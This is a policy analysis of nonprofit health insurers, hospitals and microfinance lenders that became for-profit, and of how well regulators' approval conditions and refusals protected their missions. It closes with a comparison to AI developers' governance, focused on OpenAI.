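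*Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Dafny, 2019) studied conversions in 11 states, covering 28 local markets, and separated markets where the converting plan had a large share of customers from those where it had a small one. Both the converting plan and its rivals raised their premiums in markets where the plan's share was large.

The table shows estimates, as percentages of the average premium, from Dafny's online appendix, which uses a sample of 47 states. The estimates cover employers' plans in which the insurer bears the cost of claims.

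| Insurers | Change where the converting plan's share was small | Change where its share was large |
|---|---|---|
| Converting Blue plan | +3% | +15% |
| Rivals | −3% | +10% |
| All insurers | −2% | +10% |

Only the changes in large-share markets are statistically distinguishable from zero. Rivals probably raised their prices because the dominant plan had stopped holding prices down. Large employers often pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to handle the paperwork. For those that do, premiums rose by about 2 percent in large-share markets, which could be chance.

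The average premium increase across all converting markets was under 1 percent and far from significant. The abstract of the 2012 working paper by Dafny and Subramaniam Ramanarayanan also reported no significant average effect, but a significant increase where the plan's share was large. The two results are compatible because the average combines markets where premiums rose with markets where they stayed level or fell slightly. In the appendix, the average is about what would result if large-share markets made up roughly a quarter of the total.

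In another of Dafny's estimates, her premium index, which has a mean of about 190, changes by −21.5 + 135 × s after a conversion, where s is the plan's market share beforehand. Premiums would fall by 4 percent after the conversion of a plan with 10 percent of the market, rise by 10 percent if the plan had 30 percent, and stay the same if it had about 16 percent. The individual numbers are imprecise, but they show how conversions can change premiums substantially in some cities while the national average barely changes.

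The average effect on premiums also changed between drafts. A version of the working paper quoted in The Incidental Economist's *For vs not for profit insurers* linked a 27-percentage-point increase in for-profit insurers' local market share to premiums about 7 percent higher. Every version reported an increase in large-share markets, which was about 13 percent in the quoted version, where a share above 20 percent counted as large.

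Timing explains much of the disagreement with Hall and Conover. In large-share markets, premiums were only 2 percent higher in the year of conversion, a difference that could be chance, but about 6 percent higher a year later and 12 percent higher from the third year on. Lieber (2017), in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*, reports that the conversions in all 11 of Dafny's states took place between 2001 and 2003, so Hall and Conover's survey, published in 2003, could hardly have detected increases that took three years to build up.

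Another result in Dafny's appendix limits what her study can show about charities. Some of the plans had been mutual companies, owned by their policyholders, before they became for-profit. Analyzing the two groups separately, she found that premiums rose by about 6 percent on average after mutuals converted. For nonprofits that converted directly, she estimated a fall of about 8 percent, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Anthem, a mutual that converted in 2001, ran the Blue plans in eight of the 11 states, so much of the evidence comes from one company's decisions. Her results hold when she drops any single state, but that does not test whether they depend on Anthem.

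### Who got coverage

After the conversions, the share of people under 65 with Medicaid rose by about 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 13 percent, according to Dafny's appendix. The share with any insurance did not change measurably. She thinks some families left private insurance for Medicaid, in which case taxpayers took over part of the cost.

The converted plans' rivals also saw their medical loss ratio (the share of premiums that goes to medical claims) rise by about 3.4 percentage points, while the converted plans' own ratio barely moved. In a passage reproduced in *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?*, a post by PNHP, which campaigns for public insurance, Dafny suggests that the converted plans had avoided sicker customers, which was legal at the time, and that those customers then went to competitors. She found no indirect evidence of better quality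 that might have justified the higher premiums.

Lieber's results on insurance coverage are more favourable to conversion. He used survey data on about two million adults aged 22 to 64 to study conversions in 16 states. Five years after a conversion, the share of people with any health insurance was 1.4 percentage points higher than he would have expected without one, or about a million more people insured.

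His estimate assumes that private coverage, which had been falling in the converting states relative to the others, would have kept falling without the conversions. To check this, he looked at states where regulators had blocked a conversion. Coverage there did not recover, which makes it less likely that plans had tried to convert where coverage was about to improve anyway.

But all of the increase was among healthy people without disabilities. It also came entirely from states without community rating, the rule that stops insurers from charging sick people more. Lieber infers that the plans had covered riskier customers as nonprofits than they did after converting. If a plan sheds its most expensive members, it can offer lower prices to healthy people and attract more of them.

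These conversions did some good for access, since more people ended up with insurance. They look worse on mission adherence, because the plans existed to cover people other insurers refused, and those people may have lost out. A regulator who tracked only the number of insured residents would have missed that possible harm.

### Microfinance charities that became banks

Microfinance organisations make small loans to poor people who cannot borrow from ordinary banks. Many began as charities and later became for-profit lenders so they could take deposits or raise capital. Average loan size is the usual measure of whether they still serve the poor, because poorer people tend to borrow less.

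In *Microfinance Meets the Market* (2009), Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch compared 346 microfinance institutions around the world. The banks made much larger loans than the charities, and a smaller share of their borrowers were women. This suggests that banks reach fewer of the poorest borrowers, but it does not prove that conversion is the cause. A lender may convert because its customers' businesses have grown and need bigger loans. It can also add richer customers without dropping poorer ones.

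The charities also charged higher interest rates, mainly because small loans cost more to run per dollar lent. A $20 processing cost is 20 percent of a $100 loan but only 2 percent of a $1,000 loan. A microfinance lender that cuts its rates may therefore have moved to richer customers, so prices are a less reliable guide to mission adherence in microfinance than in health insurance.

The best-known dispute over such a conversion concerns Compartamos, a Mexican lender. It began as a charity in 1990 and moved its lending into a for-profit company in 2000. In 2007 its shareholders sold about 30 percent of the company for roughly $450 million. By then it had kept to its mission on loan size and reach. It had more than 600,000 borrowers, about ten times as many as in 2000, and its average loan was still only a few hundred dollars.

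Compartamos charged interest rates above 80 percent a year. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, accused it of profiting from the poor as moneylenders do. It had already charged high rates as a charity to pay for growth, so the conversion did not create them. But after 2000, private investors could also benefit, because part of the profit increased the value of their shares. Before the sale, organisations with a public purpose, including the original charity, owned about two thirds of the company. Their ownership had not brought rates down to what a lender that only covered its costs would have charged poor borrowers.

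### Market power and legal form

Dafny's study suggests that both market power and legal form affect premiums. The dominant Blue plans were already powerful before they converted, but premiums rose only afterwards. Their market share determined how far they could raise prices, and conversion gave them a reason to do so. An insurer with a tenth of the market cannot raise premiums far without losing customers, whoever owns it, and Dafny found no evidence that small nonprofit and for-profit insurers charge different prices. Because her data include mutual companies, it is uncertain how far these findings apply to charities.

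Market power helps an organization fund work that loses money. A hospital pays for free care partly out of what it earns from insured patients, so competition that protects paying customers also makes it harder to serve those who cannot pay. If the hospital takes in $100 million from insured patients and keeps a 5 percent margin, it can give away $5 million of care without outside help. If competitors force the margin down to 1 percent, it can give away only $1 million, even if its board is as committed as ever.

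Sloan reviews research suggesting that competition also changes how nonprofits behave. California began to pay hospitals extra if more than a quarter of their patients had low incomes. Mark Duggan found that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded in much the same way, and that nonprofits pursued the money harder in counties with more for-profit competition. Nonprofits facing for-profit rivals were also more likely to record pneumonia patients under the most expensive diagnosis. For-profit hospitals did not change how they recorded diagnoses in response to nonprofit rivals.

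Imitation like this makes the effect of a conversion look too small. If a newly for-profit hospital cuts free care and its nonprofit neighbours follow, a comparison between them will show little difference, even though patients across the city receive less free care. Imitation also means that a conversion in a crowded market may change little, because rivals have already pushed the nonprofit towards commercial behaviour. The greatest risk to customers comes from converting a dominant organisation that has so far avoided such behaviour, so market concentration matters when comparing these cases with AI developers.

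### Had the mission already gone?

An organisation that has already abandoned its mission cannot lose it by converting. Beaulieu (2003), in *Health Plan Conversions*, notes that some industry and government leaders believed certain nonprofit health plans were in this position, because they thought the plans already behaved like for-profit companies.

Some health insurers moved away from their public mission without becoming for-profit. *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (GAO, 1994) reported that fewer than 20 of the 69 Blue plans, all nonprofits at the time, still served as insurers of last resort. After the Second World War, commercial insurers had offered cheaper policies to healthy people, which left the Blue plans with the more expensive customers. Some plans continued to accept everyone, and others copied their competitors. Lieber reports that in 2014 California's tax authority revoked the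 state tax exemption of Blue Shield of California, which had never become for-profit, because it had failed to offer affordable coverage or other public benefits.

Some hospitals were doing little to serve their charitable mission even before they converted. Hadley and colleagues describe a study of 15 nonprofit hospitals in Florida that became for-profit. The hospitals provided little uncompensated care both before and after converting, and less than nonprofits that did not convert.

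Some evidence does not fit the objection that these nonprofits already behaved like for-profits before they converted. Lieber's results suggest that conversion changed which customers the Blue plans covered, which should not have happened if the plans had already behaved exactly like for-profit insurers. The nonprofit hospitals in Thorpe's study were still spending 5.3 percent of their budgets on uncompensated care when they converted.

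The plan to convert may also cause some of the drift that precedes a conversion. Lieber cites industry experts who said that Blue plans changed their business practices before their conversions were final. Blue Cross of California's conversion took more than three years, which left time for such changes. A researcher who compares the year before the legal change with the year after would count these changes as the nonprofit's normal behaviour. A fairer baseline would use data from before the board began to consider converting.

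The drift also shows that nonprofit status alone did little to keep many Blue plans to their original purpose. State law was more effective for some of them. In seven states the local Blue plan was the only insurer required to accept every applicant, and in nine it was the only one required to use community rating. These duties were expensive because competitors could take the healthy customers and leave the Blue plan with the rest. Eight of the 11 plans in weak financial condition operated in the states with the most such requirements, though GAO also blamed bad management, and 11 other plans with similar obligations were financially sound.

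## Conditions and refusals: which legal safeguards held

State law kept some Blue Cross plans to their original purpose after their managers had lost interest in it. When a nonprofit asks to convert, regulators can impose similar duties through conditions of approval, which are promises they demand before letting the conversion proceed. Attorneys general have relied on such promises in hospital sales for decades, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware did so with OpenAI in 2025. In the best-known hospital cases, buyers mostly kept promises to spend a stated sum by a stated date. Promises to keep a service running were less effective because owners disputed their meaning, waited for them to expire or went bankrupt.

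### What a regulator can demand

A regulator can refuse a conversion, approve it as it stands, or approve it with conditions. State laws differ in how much power they give the regulator, and one who can withhold consent has a stronger bargaining position than one who only has a limited time to review the deal. In California, a nonprofit that runs a hospital needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells to a for-profit company. Under the North Carolina statute quoted in the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026), a charity only has to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before it sells most of its property, and the attorney general can extend the wait by another 30 days.

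Strict conditions can have the same effect as a refusal. In 2014 the Daughters of Charity, a Catholic network, agreed to sell its six Californian hospitals to Prime Healthcare, a for-profit chain. Kamala Harris, then the state's attorney general, approved the sale in February 2015 on terms so strict that the sale fell through. Prime sued her, claiming that she had acted to satisfy a health workers' union. A federal judge dismissed the case and called her actions "discretionary state decision-making", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge dismisses Prime Healthcare's suit against former California AG*. Other buyers who sue over such conditions would probably also struggle to win.

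Prime did eventually buy one of the six hospitals, St. Francis Medical Center near Los Angeles, in 2020. The California Attorney General's Office's *Verity Sale of St. Francis Medical Center to Prime Healthcare* (2020) sets out most of the conditions attorneys general usually ask for, in unusual detail. For ten years, Prime had to accept Medicaid patients and run a full hospital with a Level II trauma centre (the second-highest grade), at least 46 emergency treatment stations, 40 psychiatric beds and 50 maternity and newborn beds. Several outpatient clinics had to keep their existing number of doctors for five years.

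Attorney General Xavier Becerra also wanted at least $10.2 million of charity care a year for six years, rising with inflation. Prime had to count this care at cost and leave out bad debt, so it could not reach the target by raising its list prices or relabelling unpaid bills. It had to pay any annual shortfall within six months to a community foundation, which would pass the money to local health charities. This condition is easier to enforce than most because any shortfall shows up in the hospital's accounts and the penalty is set in advance.

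The conditions also applied to every later owner of the hospital or the land under it. Other states have usually required less, though they often add a promise to invest a set sum in buildings and equipment, and a monitor who reports on whether the buyer keeps its commitments.

### Steward in Massachusetts

In October 2010 Martha Coakley, the attorney general of Massachusetts, approved the sale of Caritas Christi, a Catholic charity with six hospitals, to Steward Health Care, an affiliate of the private-equity firm Cerberus (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Statement of Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction*, 2010). Steward promised about $400 million of capital spending over four years. After a five-month investigation, Coakley's office added protections against closure, a duty to keep psychiatric and detoxification beds, and oversight by two state agencies. In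 an announcement carried by Fierce Healthcare (*AG Coakley Restructures Deal with Steward as Part of Office's Review*), her office called this oversight unprecedented for a for-profit chain.

The monitoring lasted five years and later covered two more hospitals that Steward bought, according to Boston Orange's *AG's Office Issues Additional Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015). Steward had promised to keep one of them, Quincy Medical Center, open for ten years, or six and a half if its finances were poor, and to give 18 months' notice before any closure. Three years after the purchase, Steward announced that it would close the hospital with less than 60 days' notice, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Steward's closure of Quincy Medical Center may violate agreement* reported. The hospital closed in December 2014. Steward kept an emergency department in Quincy for some years, but the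 town lost its inpatient beds.

Steward also resisted disclosure. In 2010 it promised to cooperate fully with any investigation by the attorney general. By late 2014 the state was fining it $1,000 a week for withholding its audited accounts, according to the blog post *Enforcing AG agreements with hospital* (2014). Outsiders would have needed those accounts to judge whether Steward could survive. But a chain with thousands of employees could easily afford $52,000 a year in fines if it preferred to keep its finances private.

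In December 2015, as the monitoring period ended, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office published two final studies of the company, *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015). All six original hospitals were still open. The following year Steward sold the land and buildings of its Massachusetts hospitals to a property company for about $1.2 billion and began paying rent on them. The sale raised cash for expansion into other states but left the hospitals with a large fixed cost and no property to borrow against.

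Coakley had acknowledged in 2010 that the takeover carried risks (Sager, 2024, *'Could have predicted': Steward downfall started with former AG*). On 2 February 2024, Steward said it had no plans to close any hospital in Massachusetts. It filed for bankruptcy that May and closed Carney Hospital in Boston, one of the original six, at the end of August. Norwood Hospital, another of the six, had been shut since a flood in 2020. The other four passed to nonprofit owners, with hundreds of millions of dollars in state support. For one of them, St. Elizabeth's, the state had to seize the property by eminent domain.

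Coakley's conditions therefore protected the original hospitals for as long as they applied. Caritas was financially weak in 2010, and some of its hospitals might have closed sooner without a buyer, so even five years of protection had value. But five years is short for an institution that a town expects to use for generations. The restructuring that did the most damage came just after the monitoring ended, and the conditions gave the state no way to stop it. California's rule for St. Francis, which also binds whoever owns the land, would have given Massachusetts officials more power to act.

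### Detroit and Rhode Island

The Detroit Medical Center, a nonprofit system of eight hospitals, obtained firmer financial promises when Vanguard Health Systems bought it at the start of 2011. Vanguard committed to $850 million of capital spending over five years, including $500 million for named projects. If it fell behind on those projects, it had to put the shortfall into escrow, an account it could use only for the promised purpose. Vanguard also agreed to keep the hospitals open and maintain their charity care policy for ten years. Legacy DMC, a small nonprofit left over from the sale, monitored these commitments.

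The hospital chain Tenet bought Vanguard in 2013 and inherited its promises. Under the main investment commitment, the owners built a heart hospital and a new tower for the children's hospital. Owners have the most reason to keep this kind of promise, since new facilities attract insured patients. The contract did not cover the cleaning of surgical instruments, which surgeons complained about for years before and after the sale. There is less evidence on whether patients who could not pay were treated as well as before. The ten-year promises expired at the end of 2020.

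Rhode Island required a hospital chain to set money aside as a condition of approving a change in its ownership. In 2014, Prospect Medical Holdings, a for-profit chain, bought two nonprofit hospitals in the state, Roger Williams Medical Center and Our Lady of Fatima. Its private-equity owner later had the company borrow heavily to pay shareholders a dividend of more than $450 million. When that owner wanted to sell its stake in 2021, it needed the state's approval. Attorney General Peter Neronha gave it only after Prospect agreed to put $80 million in escrow for the two hospitals' operating and capital costs.

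Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. That spring it closed its hospitals in Delaware County, Pennsylvania, which it had also bought from a charity, in 2016. The Rhode Island hospitals were still open at the end of 2025. The escrow may have helped, since the same company owned both groups and both went through the same bankruptcy. But the Pennsylvania hospitals may have been in deeper trouble, and Rhode Island's officials were also pressing Prospect in court over unpaid suppliers. The escrow let the state collect on one part of Prospect's promise even if the company had no money, but it did not fix the hospitals' finances or find them a stable owner.

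### Mission Health and the meaning of "discontinue"

The hospital chain HCA bought Mission Health, a nonprofit system based in Asheville, North Carolina, for $1.5 billion in 2019, according to the public radio station WFDD (2026). For ten years, HCA could not discontinue certain services at Mission Hospital, including cancer care and emergency services "generally consistent with" the hospital's existing Level II trauma programme. HCA could stop a service if a local advisory board agreed, or if events outside its control made the service impossible or commercially unreasonable.

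The Dogwood Health Trust, the successor foundation, had the first right to enforce this promise. That made a grant-making charity responsible for suing one of the largest hospital companies in the country. The attorney general could act only after telling Dogwood that it had failed to enforce the promise and giving it 40 days to do so.

Cancer patients protested HCA's decision to close the cancer centre's pharmacy, and Attorney General Josh Stein told the company he was concerned, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein's Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023). Stein sued HCA on Dogwood's behalf in December 2023, and his successor, Jeff Jackson, has continued the case.

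One nurse testified that each emergency nurse looked after three patients before the sale, but routinely had four by December 2023, plus patients in the hallways. In a new area for processing arrivals, one or two nurses could have 20 to 40 patients. The state's expert, a doctor with long experience of running hospitals, had never seen a lower staffing plan in any emergency department. Federal inspectors concluded that conditions at the hospital put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Jackson's office says inspectors have reached that conclusion four times in five years, most recently in January 2026 (Carolina Journal, *Retiring judge allows Jackson's Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*).

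HCA denies the allegations. Its main legal defence, which would work even if they were true, is that it breaks the promise only by eliminating a service completely. The state argues that HCA must maintain services at their pre-sale level, and that a service has in effect stopped if it is so poor that patients cannot or will not use it.

In July 2026 Judge Julianna Theall Earp ruled that both readings were reasonable and that a trial was needed to determine what the parties had meant. The negotiators' emails contain evidence for both sides. Ronald Paulus, Mission's chief executive, told HCA in August 2018 that his board cared about the size of the foundation and about keeping the hospital's existing services for at least ten years. He wanted the list of services to be illustrative, but HCA insisted on a literal list and he gave way, writing that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't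 do the deal". HCA cites the emails as proof that it promised only not to discontinue the listed services.

Emails suggest that the state also knew in 2018, before it approved the sale, what the promise might fail to cover. A lawyer in the attorney general's office told colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to maintain current services at current levels, but that the contract did not require this and HCA said it would never have accepted such a requirement. The office demanded several other changes to the deal but left this clause unchanged. HCA now argues that the state accepted its reading and cannot change its mind. Earp declined to decide the case on that basis, partly because nobody has shown that the lawyer's view ever reached HCA.

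Jackson did win a ruling on the word "provision". HCA had argued that doctors provide medical services and a hospital supplies only the rooms, equipment and support staff, so it could keep its promise even if no doctor chose to offer the service. Earp rejected this, writing, "If HCA wanted a different result, it should have said so." She ruled that HCA has to make the services themselves available to patients.

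Other parts of the case also depend on drafting. A July 2018 draft listed "hematology/oncology", but the final list omitted hematology, the treatment of blood diseases. HCA says it therefore never promised complex care for adults with blood cancers. Earp left that dispute for trial. He also left open how often staffing may fall below trauma standards before care stops being "generally consistent" with them. HCA's chief nurse testified that the intensive care unit missed the standard fewer than four times a month, but Earp observed that a court could still find 48 misses a year too many. HCA won outright on a claim about ear, nose and throat surgery.

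Monitoring could not resolve any of this. The hospital's chief executive signed a form each year attesting that it had continuously offered the listed services, and an independent monitor reviewed HCA's compliance. But the parties disagree about the standard a monitor should check HCA's conduct against.

By August 2026 the court had not set a trial date, according to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*. The ten years end in early 2029, after which HCA may stop a service if it cannot find enough qualified staff, so most of the protected period will have passed before anyone knows what the promise required. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HCA reaches settlement agreement in North Carolina antitrust lawsuit*, HCA has also settled a separate antitrust suit by local governments, and Mission agreed to give $1 million to a new fund for low- and moderate-income patients.

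More precise conditions would have avoided much of the argument, but they also need to use the right measure. The St. Francis conditions fix the number of emergency stations and beds, but a hospital could keep all of them while cutting the nurses who staff them. Given the findings on nursing homes that cut registered nurses, a minimum number of nursing hours per patient looks like a better measure. HCA might have refused to buy Mission on those terms, but then the board would at least have known what HCA was offering.

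### Verity: can a bankruptcy court remove the conditions?

In December 2015, after the first Prime deal collapsed, Harris approved a different rescue of the Daughters of Charity hospitals, backed by investment funds. The system took the name Verity. She set 21 conditions for O'Connor Hospital in San Jose and 22 for nearby St. Louise Regional Hospital, and worded them to bind "any and all current and future owners". Verity filed for bankruptcy in August 2018.

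A bankruptcy court can sell property free of other parties' interests in it, such as a mortgage. This raises the price, and those parties usually get a share of the money instead. Santa Clara County offered $235 million for the two hospitals but wanted them free of Harris's conditions. Verity's bankers had approached more than 170 possible buyers and received no other bid. The county warned that insisting on the conditions could force the hospitals to close, according to KFF Health News' *California Attorney General And Santa Clara County Face Off*. Becerra, Harris's successor as California attorney general, replied in *Bankruptcy Should Not Be Used as a Means to Evade Responsibility* that the county would not explain why it refused to commit to the same services.

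Judge Ernest Robles of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California sided with the county in his *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (2018). He held that a promise to run an emergency room is an interest in property, because the duty falls on whoever owns the hospital and costs that owner money. He also had to find that ordinary state law allowed a sale without the conditions. California requires the attorney general's consent when a nonprofit hospital goes to a for-profit buyer, but not when it goes to a county, and counties already have a legal duty to care for the poor. Robles concluded that Becerra could not extend his powers by writing conditions that bound every future owner.

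Robles also gave the narrower reason that Becerra's office had told the court in writing that it did "not object to the sale" and could not take this back. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that a federal district judge refused to halt the sale, and it closed on 28 February 2019. The patients lost the specific guarantees, but the loss may have been small because the new public owner had a general duty to treat people who cannot pay.

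In the next sale, a private buyer, Strategic Global Management (SGM), agreed to pay $610 million for Verity's remaining four hospitals. In September 2019 Becerra consented on terms that required St. Francis to stay open for at least ten years, Seton for six and St. Vincent for five, according to *Conditions on sale of 4 California hospitals endanger deal* in Becker's Hospital Review. SGM had already accepted a shorter list of conditions, and in October Robles ruled that Verity could sell the hospitals free of any conditions beyond that list. After negotiating the wording of the order with Verity, Becerra agreed not to appeal.

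SGM still did not complete the purchase, even though it risked losing a $30 million deposit and up to $60 million in damages. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California (2020) recounted Verity's allegation that SGM's chief executive had admitted he could not raise the money. The hospitals were losing about $450,000 a day, according to the court's *Memorandum of Decision* (2019). At that rate, they lost about $32 million between Becerra's decision and SGM's deadline of 5 December. Verity then asked to close St. Vincent because no buyer wanted to run it, and the hospital shut in early 2020. Removing the conditions had not been enough to save the sale, though the dispute over them had delayed it while the hospitals were losing money.

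Prime's purchase of St. Francis in 2020 led to a third ruling against Becerra. Prime had accepted most of the usual duties in its purchase agreement and objected only to the extra ones Becerra imposed. On 12 August Robles ruled that Becerra had abused his discretion by imposing these extra duties and that Verity could sell the hospital without them. The next day Prime and Becerra settled on condition that Robles withdraw the ruling, which he did on 14 August in the *Order Approving Stipulation Resolving Debtors' Emergency Motion* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, 2020).

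The settlement cut Prime's required yearly charity care by about 8 percent, from the $10.2 million Becerra had demanded to $9.35 million. It also let Prime pay for its community programmes with grants and drop one affiliation agreement. The other conditions survived, and the attorney general can enforce them in the state courts. The order still treats the extra conditions as an interest in property, but only for that sale, and Becerra did not concede the point.

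The withdrawn ruling is therefore a poor precedent for buyers who want to escape conditions. But the August 2020 order did not affect the 2018 decision about the county. Another bankruptcy judge could find that decision persuasive but would not have to follow it. The practical danger is greater than the legal one, because once a hospital is bankrupt and has a single bidder, it may close if the attorney general insists on every condition. The duties most likely to survive are those the new buyer has agreed to.

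### CareFirst: a refusal in Maryland

Refusing a conversion avoids these enforcement problems but leaves the public with the organisation it already had. CareFirst owned the Blue Cross plans of Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. In November 2001 it announced that it would become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint, which had grown out of Blue Cross of California.

By then, the insurer was already falling short as a charity. Schramm (2001), in *Blue Cross Conversion*, a study for a Baltimore foundation, found that it had pulled out of HMO programmes for poor and elderly people and no longer wanted to be the insurer of last resort. He thought it was shedding risky customers to attract a buyer. It still had an exemption from Maryland's premium tax worth about $13 million a year and a discount on hospital charges worth $31 million. Its reserves exceeded the recommended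 minimum by about 500 percent, so he saw no financial need for a sale.

Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, held 15 days of hearings and rejected CareFirst's proposed for-profit conversion on 5 March 2003. CareFirst's consultants had advised that it needed to grow by merging, and its bankers had told the board that staying a nonprofit was not viable. But the investment firm Blackstone, which reviewed the case for the state, concluded that CareFirst could meet its capital needs on its own. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) reported that the board had barely discussed what giving up nonprofit status would mean. The company's charter committed it to providing insurance at "minimum cost and expense".

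Larsen also judged the $1.37 billion price too low, as ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003) reported. CareFirst had invited bids from WellPoint and a rival insurer, Trigon, without first obtaining a formal valuation. It treated the two bidders differently and gave weight to jobs, board seats and the managers' future roles. Larsen found that the auction seemed designed to end in a tie, and that CareFirst was relying on regulators to set the price. An auction only produces a fair price if the seller wants the highest bid, and CareFirst's managers had other interests in the deal.

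CareFirst's executives stood to make $119 million from the merger, almost 9 percent of the price, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003). Maryland's conversion law barred officers from receiving any of a nonprofit insurer's public assets beyond reasonable pay for their work. CareFirst replaced the original merger bonuses with "retention bonuses", but Larsen found that both versions broke the law, according to a Maryland General Assembly summary. He also concluded that enriching the executives had been a key motive for the conversion. Legislators repeated that finding in the preamble to a new law, held by the Maryland State Archives.

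WellPoint did not appeal, according to ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003). Community Catalyst welcomed the refusal as an important precedent after almost a decade of Blue Cross conversions (*Analyzing the CareFirst Decision*, 2003). The refusal depended on a statute that set out what the commissioner should examine, and on his having the staff and time to examine it.

### What happened to CareFirst afterwards

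Maryland's legislature did not trust CareFirst's existing board to change course. Its 2003 law banned another conversion for five years, replaced directors and created an oversight committee. It also limited directors' pay and required CareFirst to support health care for uninsured people, according to the D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2003). State politicians would appoint the committee that nominated Maryland's directors. The national Blue Cross association objected to this much state control and threatened CareFirst's right to use the Blue Cross name. A court settlement in June 2003 modified the law.

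Regulators in the other places CareFirst served objected too. In October 2003 the District of Columbia's insurance commissioner told the company to ignore Maryland's law. Delaware's commissioner complained in 2004 that some of the new directors did not know her state's plan, the American Medical News (2004) reported. Regulators of an organisation that operates across several jurisdictions can agree that its conduct should improve but want to direct it differently.

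In November 2006, CareFirst's new board dismissed William Jews, the chief executive who had led the conversion attempt. He was due about $18 million in severance. Maryland's commissioner cut this to just under $9 million, but a court sided with him in November 2009 and the commissioner appealed, according to American Medical News (2009). CareFirst's Washington affiliate later spent years in a dispute over whether it was holding excess reserves that it should have used for the community.

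The refusal left Maryland able to influence CareFirst's conduct through the board, the law and the tax exemption, but it did not turn CareFirst back into the insurer it had once been. If the sale had gone through, Maryland would have had a foundation with up to $1.37 billion and much less say over the insurer.

### Kansas and Washington State

Kansas reached a similar result with a Blue Cross plan that was a mutual company, not a charity. The plan agreed in 2001 to sell itself to Anthem for about $190 million. Kathleen Sebelius, the state's insurance commissioner, blocked the sale in February 2002 because she expected it to raise premiums. A trial court overturned her decision, but the Kansas Supreme Court restored it in 2003. The case supports a regulator's power to block a sale because of its likely effect on customers, even when the organisation's owners would be paid.

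Premera, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer in Washington State, proposed in 2002 to convert in place and give its initial stock to charitable foundations. That would have addressed who received the value. Mike Kreidler, the insurance commissioner, still refused in July 2004, partly because he feared higher premiums in the eastern half of the state, where Premera dominated the market. Dafny's later finding that premiums rose only where the converting plan was large suggests that he was right to consider this risk. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2006.

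Two decades after the refusals, none of these three insurers had become investor-owned, and all were still in business. This counts against the claim that they needed shareholders' money to survive. But they were strong, dominant insurers, so their survival is weak evidence of what would happen to a struggling hospital if a regulator blocked its sale.

It is harder to show that their customers benefited. Premera built up large reserves, and Kreidler later sought the power to consider such reserves when reviewing nonprofit insurers' rates. Nobody can observe what these insurers would have charged under Anthem or WellPoint, so the best evidence that refusal protected customers is still Dafny's research on the plans that did convert.

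### The safeguards compared

Regulators have the most bargaining power before a deal closes. No official in these cases undid a completed conversion. Massachusetts came closest when it seized St. Elizabeth's, but it had to pay for a hospital that a charity had owned 14 years earlier.

The table lists the conclusions the cases support for each type of safeguard. The cases are a handful of prominent disputes, and deals in which the buyer kept its promises attract less attention, so the table is a better guide to how safeguards fail than to how often they fail.

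| Safeguard | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money set aside | Prospect's $80 million escrow did not depend on the company staying solvent, and the two Rhode Island hospitals outlasted its Pennsylvania ones. | Promising but thin: one main case, with other differences between the hospitals |
| Measurable duty | Detroit's owners built major projects they had promised. Mission's vague promise led to years of litigation. | Fairly good for spending; thin for quality of care, which few conditions measure |
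| Independent monitor | Steward withheld its accounts despite monitoring, and Mission's monitor could not settle what the promise meant. | Fairly good that monitoring alone is not enough; thin on how much it deters |
| Expiry date | Steward sold its hospitals' property the year after monitoring ended. Most of Mission's ten years will pass before a trial decides what HCA owed. | Good that short terms leave a gap; no case here tests a permanent duty |
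| Effect in bankruptcy | A judge freed two Verity hospitals from all their conditions. At St. Francis, most conditions survived through a settlement. | Mixed: the broadest ruling was withdrawn, and no appeals court settled the question in these cases |
| Power to reverse | Refusals held at CareFirst, Premera and the Kansas plan. Nobody reversed a conversion after it closed. | Good for refusing in advance; almost none for reversing later |

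## How far the record applies to AI developers

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. They compared the case to actions against health organisations that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers replied that the comparison "misses the mark". They said OpenAI was not planning a conversion, because its nonprofit would keep control, and that the earlier cases relied on California statutes about health facilities. Both points concern what an attorney general can order. They do not settle whether investors' claims on an AI developer will change its conduct, as such claims did at some nursing homes and insurers.

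The argument that they will has four steps:

1. Conversion strengthens the incentive to cut what outsiders cannot see.
2. In health care, this changed conduct in some settings.
3. Outsiders find it hard to see an AI developer's safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or holding back a model that fails.
4. Conversion therefore puts that work at risk unless safeguards make up for it.

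Anthropic never converted, so in its case the argument compares an investor-owned developer with the charity it might have been.

### Employees who own shares

OpenAI's history suggests that the legal form of the entity controlling a company matters less than who holds a financial stake in the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI developers protected themselves against ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes to employees and suppliers they could not replace. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had no duty to make a profit, yet it took Altman back once the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs.

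The staff had a lot of money at risk. A share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so a $1 million stake would have grown to about $2.8 million. OpenAI's lawyers reject the suggestion that money motivated the employees. Loyalty to Altman and self-interest both gave the staff reason to act as they did that week, so we cannot tell from the episode which mattered more.

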